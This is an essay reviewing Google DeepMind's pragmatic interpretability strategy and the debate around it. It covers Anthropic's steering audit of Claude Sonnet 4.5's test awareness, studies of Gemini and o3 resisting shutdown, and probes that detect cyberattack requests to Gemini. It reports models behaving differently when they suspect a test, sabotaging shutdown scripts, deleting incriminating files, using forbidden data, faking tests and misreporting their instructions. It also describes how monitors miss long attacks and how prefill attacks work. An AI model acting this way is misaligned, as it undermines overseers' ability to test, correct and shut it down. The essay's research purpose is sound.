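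The team put a lot of work into Gemma Scope 2 even though it had stopped prioritising sparse autoencoders nine months earlier. The release was mainly a set of tools for other people, and it applied several lessons from the March update. The researchers made the chat autoencoders by fine-tuning existing ones on the models' own replies, as the update had recommended, and they added a penalty for features that are active too often. The team no longer expected better autoencoders to make models easy to understand soon. In its pragmatic strategy, published the same month as Gemma Scope 2, it drew on this experience to give more general advice about testing methods on real tasks.

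## Google DeepMind's pragmatic strategy of December 2025

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team urged more researchers to join it in moving away from complete reverse engineering. Under the new strategy, researchers pick a safety problem, find a version of it that they can measure on today's models, and try the simplest methods first.

The team's priority is a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It wants its research to be useful within about ten years, and it especially values work that would help if AGI arrives in two to five. Even if AGI were 20 years away, the team would want to test often whether its research was working, because it thinks long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps.

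### From a theory of change to a proxy task

A focused project starts with a theory of change, an account of how the research could help AGI go well. The researchers then choose a North Star, the safety goal that the project serves. Usually they can't work on this goal directly because it concerns future models, so they choose a proxy task, which is measurable on today's models and stands in for the North Star.

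The researchers judge a proxy task by asking whether success on it would convince them that they had made progress toward the North Star. Reducing an autoencoder's reconstruction error failed this test.

In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described how the team chooses problems to work on. It starts with problems that need to be solved for AGI to go well, narrows these to the ones interpretability researchers are unusually well placed to solve, and then to the ones it can study on current models. He thought interpretability researchers had an advantage in working with a model's internals, investigating the causes of strange behaviour, and coming up with explanations nobody had considered.

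The team gave the hypothetical example of catching a scheming model, which pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. The theory of change is that developers who catch such a model can do something about it. This is too broad to guide a project, so the researchers need a narrower North Star.

Researchers might aim to identify hidden goals in powerful future systems. As a proxy task, they could run an auditing game like Anthropic's, in which colleagues try to discover a model's secret goal. The DeepMind team admired that experiment but thought it was far from a perfect proxy, because searching the training data for suspicious documents might not work on a model that was really scheming.

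Alternatively, the North Star could be to detect deception. The proxy task might then be to detect lies that models tell without prompting from researchers, such as when someone asks a model about software tests it faked. The researchers would first have to find such cases and show that the model was probably being deceptive, because if it had made a mistake, they would be building a detector for mistakes. The team thought it would be reasonable to put off studying lie detection until better examples were available.

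If the researchers did go ahead, they could first have another model read the chains of thought, and then train a linear probe. They would design a new method only if both failed.

### How a good score can mislead

Researchers can do well on a proxy task without getting closer to the North Star. The team gave the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now".

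Suppose a benchmark contains 100 lies, and the model writes an admission like this before 95 of them. A detector that relies on these admissions catches 95% of the lies. A future scheming model might write an admission before only two lies in 100, and the same detector would then catch 2%. The benchmark would not reveal this weakness, because a detector that recognised deception itself might also score 95%. Further work to raise the score could even make the detector less reliable on future models, by tuning it more closely to the admissions today's models write.

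The team therefore recommended that researchers keep looking for ways a method could improve on the proxy without getting closer to the goal, test their methods on different kinds of data, and change the proxy when it stops being useful. In this example, researchers could delete the admissions from the transcripts and run the detector again.

Researchers can also make a proxy more realistic by adding restrictions. For example, people may not be able to judge the outputs of an AI much more intelligent than they are. To simulate this, researchers could bar themselves from reading a current model's outputs and let only a weaker model read them.

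Some problems don't yet have a good proxy. For example, the team considers it extremely important to detect deception in future models that might reason in lists of numbers instead of words, but it doesn't know what those models will look like. In such cases it usually prefers to wait. One commenter proposed that researchers could go ahead without a proxy if they could explain why one was hard to find and why they still expected to make progress. Someone replied that this was reasonable but "a high bar".

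### Simple methods first

The team has a rule for choosing techniques, "method minimalism", under which researchers should spend a few days on prompting, steering vectors, probes and reading the chain of thought before they try anything more elaborate. They can also try a prefill attack, in which they force a model to begin its answer with words such as "My secret plan is" and let it continue.

Simple methods give results sooner. Each extra layer of complexity adds settings to adjust and places for bugs, which is especially a problem on the largest models. The team also thought interpretability researchers, itself included, were biased toward sophisticated techniques because these techniques are intellectually satisfying. When Anthropic needed to stop a model from recognising that it was being tested, the best method was a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts.

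Whether a method counts as simple depends on the tools a team already has. The Google DeepMind team thinks researchers who have trained cross-layer transcoders and can easily make attribution graphs should use them routinely.

When the standard methods fail, the researchers should find out why, try to fix the problem, and compare the new method with the old ones on the same task. The team said it would welcome a very complex technique, including one from ambitious reverse engineering, if it verifiably worked.

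One project that the team supervised did need a new method. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang wanted to control what a model learns when every example in its training data contains a misleading cue. For instance, a capable model might notice hints in all its training data that it is in training, and learn to behave well only when it sees them. For their proxy task, they had to stop a model from learning such a cue without changing the data. Several approaches failed, including removing unwanted concepts from the updates to the model's weights. They succeeded by removing those concepts from the model's activations during training.

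Google DeepMind's team was enthusiastic about this kind of work but saw obstacles to using it commercially. Developers would have to change their training systems considerably, and they might get the same benefit from better data. Enough training pressure can also break any such intervention.

### Exploratory projects and the two-week limit

The team wanted some projects to begin without a task. In these exploratory projects, researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed period and then look for a proxy task to test what they have found. The team aims for two weeks, though it accepts that some research needs longer. The researchers should stop every few days to ask what they have learned, and at the end they should ideally discuss it with someone outside the project. If they still have no task, they can set one more time limit, but the team advises against extending a second time.

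Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin's study of reasoning models, which the team also supervised, shows how this can work. A reasoning model is a language model with extra training that teaches it to work through a problem at length before answering. Venhoff and Arcuschin compared one with the base model from which developers had made it. At each token, they measured how much the two models' predictions differed, using the KL divergence:

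D = Σ p(t) ln(p(t) / q(t))

Here p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next token t, and the sum covers all possible tokens. Suppose the only choices are "Wait" and "So". If the reasoning model gives "Wait" a 50% probability and the base model gives it 45%, D is about 0.005. If the base model instead gives it only 1%, D is about 1.6.

In the real models, the large differences were mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to correct itself. When the researchers had the base model continue from "Wait", it corrected itself fairly well. They therefore guessed that the base model could already correct itself but didn't do so at the right points.

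To test the idea, the researchers built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the answer, the reasoning model determined when it should backtrack, and a steering vector made it do so. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The researchers hadn't planned this task at the start, but it tested their explanation in a way that another chart of differences between the models could not.

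The team wants these tests to avoid relying on interpretability's own concepts. For example, researchers might find a feature that affects the output and whose label suggests it represents awareness of being tested, but this is weak evidence. They would have better evidence if a steering vector made from prompts about testing changed how often the model resorts to blackmail.

Researchers can also start with a tentative task and revise it after a few days. The team did this with transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro, one of Google's most advanced models at the time. It first looked for strange behaviour and found, among other things, that the model had written "My trust in reality is fading". It also looked for signs that the model knew it was being tested. The team found the work much more productive once it had a goal.

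The two-week limit is most useful if promising ideas usually show early signs of success. A researcher could try about 26 directions a year at two weeks each, instead of two at six months each. But if an important discovery needs six months of work before it shows encouraging results, the researcher will probably abandon it. The team acknowledged that its approach might miss some major breakthroughs for this reason, and that its members disagreed about how much basic science to do. It wanted some of the field to keep doing undirected research, but expected too many people to choose it because they enjoy it.

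### Realistic models or artificial ones

For exploration, the team prefers what it calls robustly useful settings, which resemble future AI systems in important ways and could help with safety for more than one reason. Reasoning models and real cases of deception qualify. Toy models and small, old language models such as GPT-2 Small don't, because researchers can easily spend their time on quirks that exist nowhere else. The history of superposition research gives this preference some support, since researchers still disagree about how much Elhage and colleagues' toy networks reveal about real ones.

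The team also excluded model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a particular fault. One commenter objected that these may be better proxies than the problems of current models, because future systems could be costly to evaluate, aware of their situation and scheming, and researchers can build some of these properties into a model now. For example, prefill attacks may work well today because models don't check for them. Researchers could test how long this will last by making a model that knows about such attacks.

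In reply, a defender of the post agreed that a model organism is useful for testing something specific that researchers expect in future models, but doubted that they would learn much from exploring one freely. The commenter largely accepted this, but still thought that researchers developing new methods should concentrate on model organisms. The disagreement matters because the two kinds of test could favour different tools. For example, prefill attacks might work better than white-box methods on a current model but worse on a more suspicious one.

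### From "mechanistic and interpretability" to "mechanistic or interpretability"

The team wrote that its new work isn't really mechanistic interpretability, but something broader, and that the name doesn't matter. It now uses "mechanistic" for anything that works with a model's weights or activations, and "interpretability" for anything that tries to understand or explain behaviour. This gives four kinds of research:

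| | To understand or explain behaviour | For other purposes |
|---|---|---|
| **White-box methods** | Mechanistic interpretability, such as tracing a circuit | "Model internals", such as using a probe as a monitor |
| **Black-box methods** | Black-box interpretability, such as reading a chain of thought | Standard machine learning |

The team had previously limited itself to the top left of the table. It now works on everything except standard machine learning.

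The team no longer believes that looking inside a model is inherently more rigorous than studying its behaviour. Both approaches can mislead, and the team thinks rigour comes mostly from trying to disprove explanations and combining several kinds of evidence. Black-box methods had also done better than it expected. Prefill attacks, for example, had become the best method for getting models to reveal secret knowledge, and when Gemini resisted being shut down, the researchers found the cause by reading its chain of thought and changing the prompt.

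### Why the team changed course

Models had become much more interesting to study. By 2025 they sometimes cheated on tasks, recognised when they were being tested or pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers had previously been able to discuss most of these problems only in theory. Better techniques for making model organisms also let researchers study such behaviour when they already knew its cause.

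The team had been disappointed by the progress of ambitious reverse engineering, including its own. It still saw several major obstacles:

- **Approximation error.** The team saw no sign that the errors of autoencoders and similar tools were going away.
- **Superposition across layers.** A model may spread a feature over several layers, so researchers can't find it by studying each layer separately.
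- **Self-repair.** When researchers remove one part of a model, other parts can compensate, so the removed part seems less important than it was.
- **Long tasks.** A modern model may write thousands of words, use software tools and react to the results. Most existing methods explain how a model chooses one token.

Suppose a component adds 5 to a model's score for the correct answer. If researchers remove it and a later component increases its own contribution by 4, the score falls by only 1. The researchers could then conclude that the first component adds 1 rather than 5.

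Researchers have also tried to build models that are easier to interpret from the start, but the team saw no sign that this would become cheap enough to use for the most capable models.

Despite these obstacles, the team said it "can't rule out" that more ambitious goals, such as complete reverse engineering, would succeed with time and investment, and it didn't want everyone to stop pursuing them. It argued that reverse engineering is one bet among several, that interpretability can be useful without it, and that an additional researcher would probably do more good working on practical safety tasks. It also wanted to judge ambitious work by whether it helps with such tasks rather than by approximation error.

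The claim about an additional researcher depends on how many people already do each kind of work, which the team found hard to estimate. The team believed that most of the field favoured curiosity-driven basic science, but was less sure that ambitious reverse engineering in particular was overcrowded.

Others remained more optimistic about the original goal. Leo Gao of OpenAI published a case for ambitious interpretability within a week, and in October 2026 Cammarata argued that neural networks are much easier to interpret than researchers had feared.

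### The research areas in the companion post

Google DeepMind published a companion post, *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?*, on the same day. The team separated the two because it thought readers might accept its way of working but prefer other problems. It suggested these areas, among others:

| Research area | Example of a project |
|---|---|
| Model biology | Find out what drove a model to take a harmful action |
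| Monitoring | Build probes that detect deception or sabotage while a model works |
| Reasoning models | Find which steps in a long chain of thought led to the answer |
| Automated interpretability | Have AI agents carry out investigations with interpretability tools |
| Model diffing | Compare a model before and after safety training to see what changed |
| Data-centric interpretability | Search large collections of transcripts for strange behaviour |
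| AI psychology | Study whether, and in what sense, models have goals and beliefs |
| Finding proxy tasks | Turn naturally occurring misbehaviour into tests that others can repeat |

Much of this work serves what the team calls the science of misalignment. Suppose a model introduces a security flaw into important monitoring software. If the model was scheming, its developers should raise the alarm, and they will need strong evidence to persuade anyone to take drastic action. If it was confused, they should fix the problem without overreacting.

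This approach only requires the team to explain what a model did in one situation, whereas Olah hoped to make a claim about every situation. The team can therefore make a convincing case without a complete list of features. It thinks interpretability is good at producing qualitative insights but weak at being complete or precise, and it chose its problems accordingly. However, someone has to notice the suspicious action before the team can explain it.

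The team considered reasoning models especially neglected. Much of these models' computation passes through text sampled partly at random, so researchers can't easily trace it with methods designed for a single token. Editing a sentence in the chain of thought can put the model into an unnatural state, and having the model generate a new sentence may change the rest of its reasoning completely.

In one approach, which the team calls thought branches, researchers keep the beginning of a chain of thought and have the model finish it many times. To find out how important a sentence is, they do this once from just before it and once from just after:

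Importance = P(correct | text up to and including the sentence) − P(correct | text before the sentence)

If 40 of 100 attempts starting just before the sentence succeed, and 85 of 100 starting just after it succeed, the sentence raises the chance of a correct answer by 45 percentage points. With 100 attempts from each place, a difference of less than about ten points could easily be due to chance. The method identifies which steps matter, but researchers would still need other tools to explain why the model wrote them.

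### How Jack Lindsey's team worked

The DeepMind researchers asked Jack Lindsey, who led a group of five at Anthropic, to compare his approach with theirs. His group began with an interesting question or behaviour and tried whatever seemed promising, including features, probes and steering, until it understood what was happening. Lindsey found objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research, and he was wary of focusing on them too much.

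Christina Lu led a project of this kind under Lindsey's supervision. It started from the vague question "What is the Assistant?", and the researchers spent a month or two trying different things without a clear goal. They eventually found that the model's activations varied most along a direction that seemed to represent its usual character as an assistant. They could then test whether holding the model at a high value in that direction made it better at resisting jailbreaks and less likely to flatter users, without making it less capable.

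Google DeepMind's team agreed that the project might have gone nowhere if Lu and colleagues had tried to choose a task at the start. It might also have struggled under a limit of two weeks with one extension. The team thought Lindsey's group could safely be more relaxed because it was unusually good at recognising promising ideas and had early access to new models and private training data. The first people to look inside a new model have a good chance of finding something interesting. The team didn't expect most of its readers to be in that position.

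The difference was therefore mostly about when to introduce a task, since both groups wanted one eventually.

### Ngo's objection and the case for incremental work

According to *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers were working on pragmatic interpretability. The category is loose, since the review includes Amodei among the people associated with the approach, though he wanted something closer to a full brain scan. LessWrong readers were divided over how much *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* mattered. In December 2026, a prediction market gave the post a 45% chance of being among the site's top fifty posts of 2025.

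Richard Ngo doubted the reasoning behind the strategy. He argued that people who keep asking how their work will have an impact within ten years, a question Newton and Darwin could not have answered, are less likely to make important scientific contributions. He had made a similar case for curiosity in reply to Charbel-Raphaël.

Ngo later distinguished three kinds of safety research. Science is meant to discover something fundamental about intelligence, engineering is meant to make models safer without necessarily discovering anything fundamental, and a third kind mainly produces evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. He thought ambitious interpretability had aimed at science, while pragmatic interpretability aimed at engineering and might drift toward persuasion. For example, a project to stop models from behaving differently in tests could help fix the models, but it could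 also end up being used to make more convincing demonstrations of danger.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress is incremental. He thought that monitoring chains of thought, interpreting reasoning models and restricting what untrusted models can do could each be enough to prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could know this in advance. Ngo answered that this relies on luck, and that engineering work can also do harm. Shah accepted that any area of safety research, including scientific work, might make things worse, but expected the overall effect to be clearly positive.

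Shah was also surprised that Ngo put the chance of catastrophe below 50%. Shah thinks success in a complicated situation usually follows a logistic curve, on which the probability of success is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) and x measures how favourable the situation is. Small improvements have the most effect in the middle of this curve, so someone who thinks the odds are moderate should expect incremental work to help. Increasing x by 0.4 raises a 50% chance of success to about 60%, but raises a 1% chance only to about 1.5%.

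This is a good argument, but it assumes that people can tell which changes are improvements. Shah recognised the view that they can't as a possible exception, though he thought few people would really hold it. Ngo's position seems fairly close to that view, since he was unsure whether much of the work on AI safety was good, bad or neutral. The two therefore disagreed mostly about how well researchers can judge the effects of their work. Researchers can use a proxy task to test whether a method works, but not whether using it will make the world safer.

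Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had driven much of the progress in AI, and so had helped create the dangers safety researchers now face. Ngo replied that early AI researchers had at least been trying to understand cognition, and that the field gave up that aim when it began training ever larger networks to do well on measurable targets. He admitted that such explanations are easy to find after the fact.

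*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) defended open-ended research with the example of Galileo. In 1600, glassmakers in Murano, near Venice, were making spectacles, which were very useful. Galileo later used Murano glass to improve the telescope from threefold to twentyfold magnification and showed the Venetian Senate that it could reveal ships long before they were visible to the naked eye. He had no practical reason to point it at the sky, but when he did, he found the moons of Jupiter. David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, thinks AI offers a similar opportunity because it is the first intelligence that people can take apart and inspect.

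One reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, because he hoped to help settle whether the Earth moves around the Sun. Bau agreed and revised the essay. Galileo's example also partly supports Google DeepMind's approach, since he tested his telescope on ships, where anyone could check what it showed, before he used it to study something unknown. But a rule that every project must serve a practical goal would have limited him to uses such as watching ships.

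### Whether the failure was foreseeable

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thanked Nanda in a comment for changing direction openly, since "most people pivot quietly", but thought the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. Hendrycks had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved problems in machine learning safety because he doubted the mechanistic approach. He blamed the approach's long dominance partly on a culture of "genius worship", especially toward Olah.

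The post partly supports this criticism. The team thanked several people who had made the post's main points earlier, and said that Shah had been right about many of them "well before we were". Olah had also warned in 2023 that the original plan had a significant chance of failing.

The plan could still have been worth trying, because a 10% chance of solving a very important problem can justify a project that will probably fail. Hendrycks has a stronger case that the field put too much effort into it for too long. Google DeepMind's team thinks it learned little about the promise of autoencoders in the first six months, and would have learned faster if it had tested them on practical tasks from the start. It also doubts that it could have reached a confident conclusion without those tests.

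### Whether metrics crowd out understanding

A different objection, from Yogesh's *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), is that the strategy combines the disadvantages of basic science and engineering. Yogesh distinguishes between what researchers learn about a model and how much they improve a practical measure, such as the rate of deception. Both matter, but improvement in a measure is much easier to see, so researchers may come to treat it as the only kind of progress. They also have to do the extra work of studying a model's internals while competing against black-box methods that don't require it. The research that continues may then be whatever beat those methods, even if other work taught people more.

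The team had anticipated part of this. A proxy task can be a test of understanding, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from behaving deceptively. The team's researchers had claimed that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusals. This implied that removing the direction would make the model answer harmful requests, and it did. The team also puts less emphasis on beating other methods in projects that aim to explain something.

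Yet the team thinks most of interpretability's contributions to safety are new methods, because facts about today's models may not apply to future ones. Two researchers it supervised, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, had used autoencoders to find features that seem to indicate whether a model can recall facts about a person or thing. By changing these features, they could make the model invent facts about an unfamiliar subject or decline to answer a simple question. The team valued this work more as evidence that autoencoders can help researchers make discoveries than for what it showed about why models make things up. Yogesh therefore has reason to worry that understanding models will come second.

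Yogesh's main example is less convincing. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which train a model to describe activations in words. Yogesh argues that they may fail on both scoreboards, because researchers can't trace a description back to particular parts of the activations, and the model might describe thoughts that aren't there. These problems are serious, but their existence doesn't show that practical tests caused them. Researchers could use such tests to look for invented descriptions, for instance by checking whether a description predicts what the model will do next.

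## Three applications by which to judge the pragmatic approach

When Google DeepMind's team announced its strategy, it illustrated the approach with Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its own study of Gemini resisting shutdown. A month later, it published a paper on probes that detect attempts to misuse Gemini. All three projects used fairly simple methods on commercial models, but they differed a lot in how much they needed the models' internals.

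### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it put the model in invented situations that gave it a motive to misbehave. In one, the model has been passing a company's techniques to students and learns that a compliance scan may soon expose this. It could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a record.

Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned action in 100 situations of this kind, while the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 took one in about 11%. But in more than 80% of them, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it seemed to be in a test. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), models rarely do anything harmful when they mention this, so the perfect score might partly result from the model recognising the test. Researchers could discard the runs in which the model mentions a test, but it might also recognise a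 test without mentioning it.

Anthropic's researchers therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer of the model and used it to compare an early version of Sonnet 4.5 with the final one. Features for fake or suspicious content, fiction and machine-generated text were among those that had become more active on the tests. In the 100 invented situations, the researchers measured this activity only while the model was reading the prompt, so the increase didn't just reflect the model's own remarks about testing.

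They then tried to suppress the model's awareness of being in a test. For one steering vector, they recorded the activations at the end of two sentences and subtracted one from the other:

v = a("The following is a fictional scenario.") − a("The following is a real scenario.")

They replaced the activation x at every token with x − cv, where v is a vector and c sets the strength of the change. They made four vectors from pairs of prompts and took ten more from the autoencoder's features.

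Suppressing any of the 14 made Sonnet 4.5 mention tests less often. The effect on its behaviour depended on the direction and on the test:

| Test | Runs in which the model mentioned testing | Misaligned actions | Misaligned actions with awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented situations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
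| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The figure of about 8% that Google DeepMind's team quoted is the worst result among 14 directions. Most of the others gave zero or between 1% and 5%. The 8% therefore isn't an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave if it never suspected a test. Sonnet 4's rate was 11%, but 100 prompts are too few to distinguish that from 8%. The gap between the models was much larger on research sabotage, where Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40% of runs. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained only part of the improvement.

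Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, also doubted that it was the main explanation, because the model had improved even on tests that it had no way to tell apart from real use.

### Whether the steering itself caused bad behaviour

Steering a model strongly enough in any direction might damage its judgement. To test for this, Anthropic suppressed ten random autoencoder features as strongly as the chosen ones. The model took no misaligned actions, so general damage is unlikely to explain the effect of suppressing the chosen features.

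This check doesn't rule out that a vector combines "this is a test" with "behave ethically". Subtracting such a vector would make the model behave worse even if recognising tests had no effect on its behaviour. Anthropic couldn't exclude this but thought it unlikely, because the pairs of prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour. The financial-crime test is further evidence against it, because a vector that directly weakened the model's ethics would probably have had some effect there, and none of the vectors did.

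I would worry more about the feature for suspicious content, if only because a model needs some suspicion to behave well outside tests.

A model that is less alert to anything fake might also go along with harmful instructions it would otherwise have questioned. In longer simulated conversations, suppressing this feature led Sonnet 4.5 to train a system on user data marked "do not use", while acknowledging that this broke the rules. Most of the failures Anthropic saw involved this kind of compliance, and the model didn't seem to be pursuing goals of its own. When it deleted the incriminating files in the scenario about the students, it didn't discuss the decision, as it usually does when it misbehaves without steering. Anthropic suggested that the steering might have degraded its reasoning somewhat.

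The researchers also checked whether these features matter without steering. They collected 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model and excluded those that mentioned testing. Among the rest, the features' activity predicted which responses were misaligned, but only slightly better than chance.

### Why the autoencoder gained no advantage

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda credited the audit's success to the pair-of-prompts method, which autoencoders had not beaten despite all the effort put into them.

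Neither source of directions did clearly better in Anthropic's results. In the longer conversations, the directions that increased several kinds of bad behaviour included one autoencoder feature and one vector from a pair of prompts. The researchers didn't match the strengths of the two kinds of direction, so the comparison wasn't fair. But similar results are enough to support Nanda's point, since a pair of prompts takes a minute to write, while an autoencoder needs a large training run.

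A likely reason for the tie is that researchers can write two prompts that differ in the concept they care about, whereas with an autoencoder they have to choose from the features it has learned. None of the ten features simply represented being in a safety test. The nearest included "living in a simulation or dream" and "lessons or tests from fate or God".

The autoencoder was more useful for finding out what had changed during training. Even here, the researchers had other evidence. The model had begun to mention tests more often, and they could exaggerate this change using only the scores that two versions of a model give to each possible next token:

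amplified score = new score + α(new score − old score)

With α above zero, the amplified model mentioned tests more often, and often earlier in its response.

None of these alternatives could show what Sonnet 4.5 would do if it stopped suspecting a test, so this project did need the model's internals. But steering didn't fix the tests, and Anthropic concluded that it needed more realistic ones. The problem soon returned with Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic declined to report full results for three families of scenarios because the model so often recognised them as tests, according to a passage from the model's system card quoted by Simon Willison, a software developer.

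### Why Gemini resisted shutdown

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies the risk of losing control of AI, asked models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, they saw a warning that requesting the next problem would shut down the computer they were working on. The models could prevent this by altering the shutdown script. In *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025), Palisade reported that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of the first 100 runs. Some OpenAI models did so even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

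A model's failure to allow its own shutdown could be early evidence of a drive to survive. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated this possibility in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025), mainly by reading Gemini 2.5 Pro's chain of thought. Whenever Gemini was told to allow the shutdown but didn't, it wrote that it had to finish its main task or at least save its progress. In 89% of these cases, it also wondered whether the situation was a puzzle in which dealing with the shutdown message was the real challenge.

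The researchers then changed the instructions to test this explanation, with 1,000 runs for each version:

| Version | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow the shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace Gemini | 100% |
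| No advance instruction, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

In the first row, the researchers counted anything except immediately requesting the next problem as a failure, including an attempt to submit answers early, so the row doesn't show that Gemini sabotaged the script 93% of the time. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, and by that measure Gemini had complied in every run that included an instruction to allow the shutdown.

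The rewritten instructions gave shutdown priority, but they also included a direction to keep requesting problems, because Gemini had sometimes tried to comply by no longer issuing commands. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore come from a clearer explanation of what to do. The last row of the table is stronger evidence against a survival drive, because Gemini still faced shutdown but no longer had an unfinished task.

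### Palisade's follow-up and the Codex models

Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, with less success. Codex-mini, an OpenAI model specialised for programming, still prevented shutdown in 47% of runs when Palisade told it to allow it even if it hadn't finished. All the models tested resisted shutdown more when warned that they would "never run again".

Palisade's instructions also worked less well than Google DeepMind's when Google DeepMind's researchers tried them in their own version of the experiment. Google DeepMind's wording stopped resistance in o3 and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, in all 500 runs of each. BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, written by a participant in a one-week project, confirmed part of this. In its tests, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's wording and never resisted with wording modelled on Google DeepMind's.

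Palisade later found that some Codex models occasionally resisted even with Google DeepMind's wording. Google DeepMind's team couldn't examine these models but guessed that training on programming had made them treat the script as a coding puzzle. A commenter on Palisade's post had a similar impression of codex-mini, since disabling the script seemed to be the only interesting programming task it had. After the commenter rewrote the instructions as an explicit scoring scheme, codex-mini resisted in 1 of 100 runs. But the commenter had refined the wording on that model, so the result may overstate how well the wording works. In February 2026, Palisade reported a similar experiment with a robot. In simulated trials, explicit instructions again reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it.

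Some readers thought the focus on ambiguity missed the danger. One argued that capable models will tend to avoid shutdown because doing so helps with almost any goal, and that developers can't write an instruction against every harmful shortcut. A defender of the study replied that the source of the goal matters a great deal. If a model resists shutdown only to finish the task in its prompt, developers can add a limit to the prompt, but that may not work if the model has survival as a goal in itself. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accepted that Gemini might have a mild preference for survival. They argued only that this experiment was too sensitive to wording to measure such a preference.

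The study didn't use Gemini's internals, but it did need a readable chain of thought, which OpenAI doesn't provide for o3. Palisade could ask OpenAI's models to explain themselves, but one claimed that it had been instructed to override the shutdown, when its instructions were the opposite. The lack of a full chain of thought also affected *Why Did My Model Do That* (2026), a later project on distinguishing scheming from confusion, which Rajamanoharan and Nanda advised. In a discussion of that work, one author regretted stating a conclusion about o3 too strongly without the full chain of thought. A companion post, *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* (2026), recommends putting effort into making test situations less contrived, since a model's motives are hard to judge if the situation makes little sense.

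### Why simple probes missed attacks on Gemini

The linear probe that beat Google DeepMind's autoencoders detected harmful requests almost perfectly, but a probe of this kind would have failed badly in a product. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team adapted probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because they resemble ordinary questions from programmers and security staff.

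The main problem was prompt length. Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, and a harmful request may be a tiny part of one. A standard linear probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose a prompt contains an attack of 100 tokens that score 5 each, surrounded by 900,000 tokens of harmless code that score −1 each. The average is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for the code alone.

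One solution is to use the highest score instead of the average, but this causes false alarms. If one harmless token in a million gets a high score by chance, a prompt of 900,000 tokens has about a 59% chance of containing at least one such token.

The design that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise. It calculates a weighted average for every run of ten tokens and uses the highest:

score = maximum over t of (Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ), for tokens j = t − 9 to t

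Here vⱼ is a token's score and αⱼ is the weight the probe learned to give it. One odd token now has less influence, but a short attack can still stand out.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with a plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Probe with learned weights over the whole prompt | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
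| Probe using the highest scores | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Selected probe, using runs of ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro reading the prompt | 13.4% | 0.2% | 2.21% |

The overall error combines these tests with several others. The researchers weighted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because nearly all users are harmless. They made the long prompts by lengthening shorter requests with code that Gemini had recalled from public repositories, so the table doesn't show how accurate the probes are on real long conversations.

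The researchers trained the selected probe without any long prompts. Training a probe directly on long prompts reduced the overall error to 2.38% but was 22 times as expensive.

### What the probes saved

Kramár and colleagues wrote that their best probe outperformed all the language models, but in their detailed results Flash and Pro were slightly ahead. The uncertainties are large enough that the probes and these two models could be about equally accurate. But a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model read the prompt, because it uses activations that Gemini has already computed to answer the user.

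The researchers got the best results by using the probe to classify the clear cases and Flash to classify the uncertain ones. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either method alone, and a combination could beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. These differences are also uncertain, but even matching Flash's accuracy at that cost would be a large saving.

This project needed Gemini's internals only to make monitoring affordable, since a language model could recognise an attack from the text. Nobody had to understand what the probe was detecting. The work informed Google's use of probes in publicly available versions of Gemini.

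The work also took more than the simplest method, because an ordinary probe failed and the researchers had to find out why before they could fix it, much as the team's strategy recommends. They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions, to try about 2,500 probe designs. Its final design was much more complicated than the selected probe but not measurably better.

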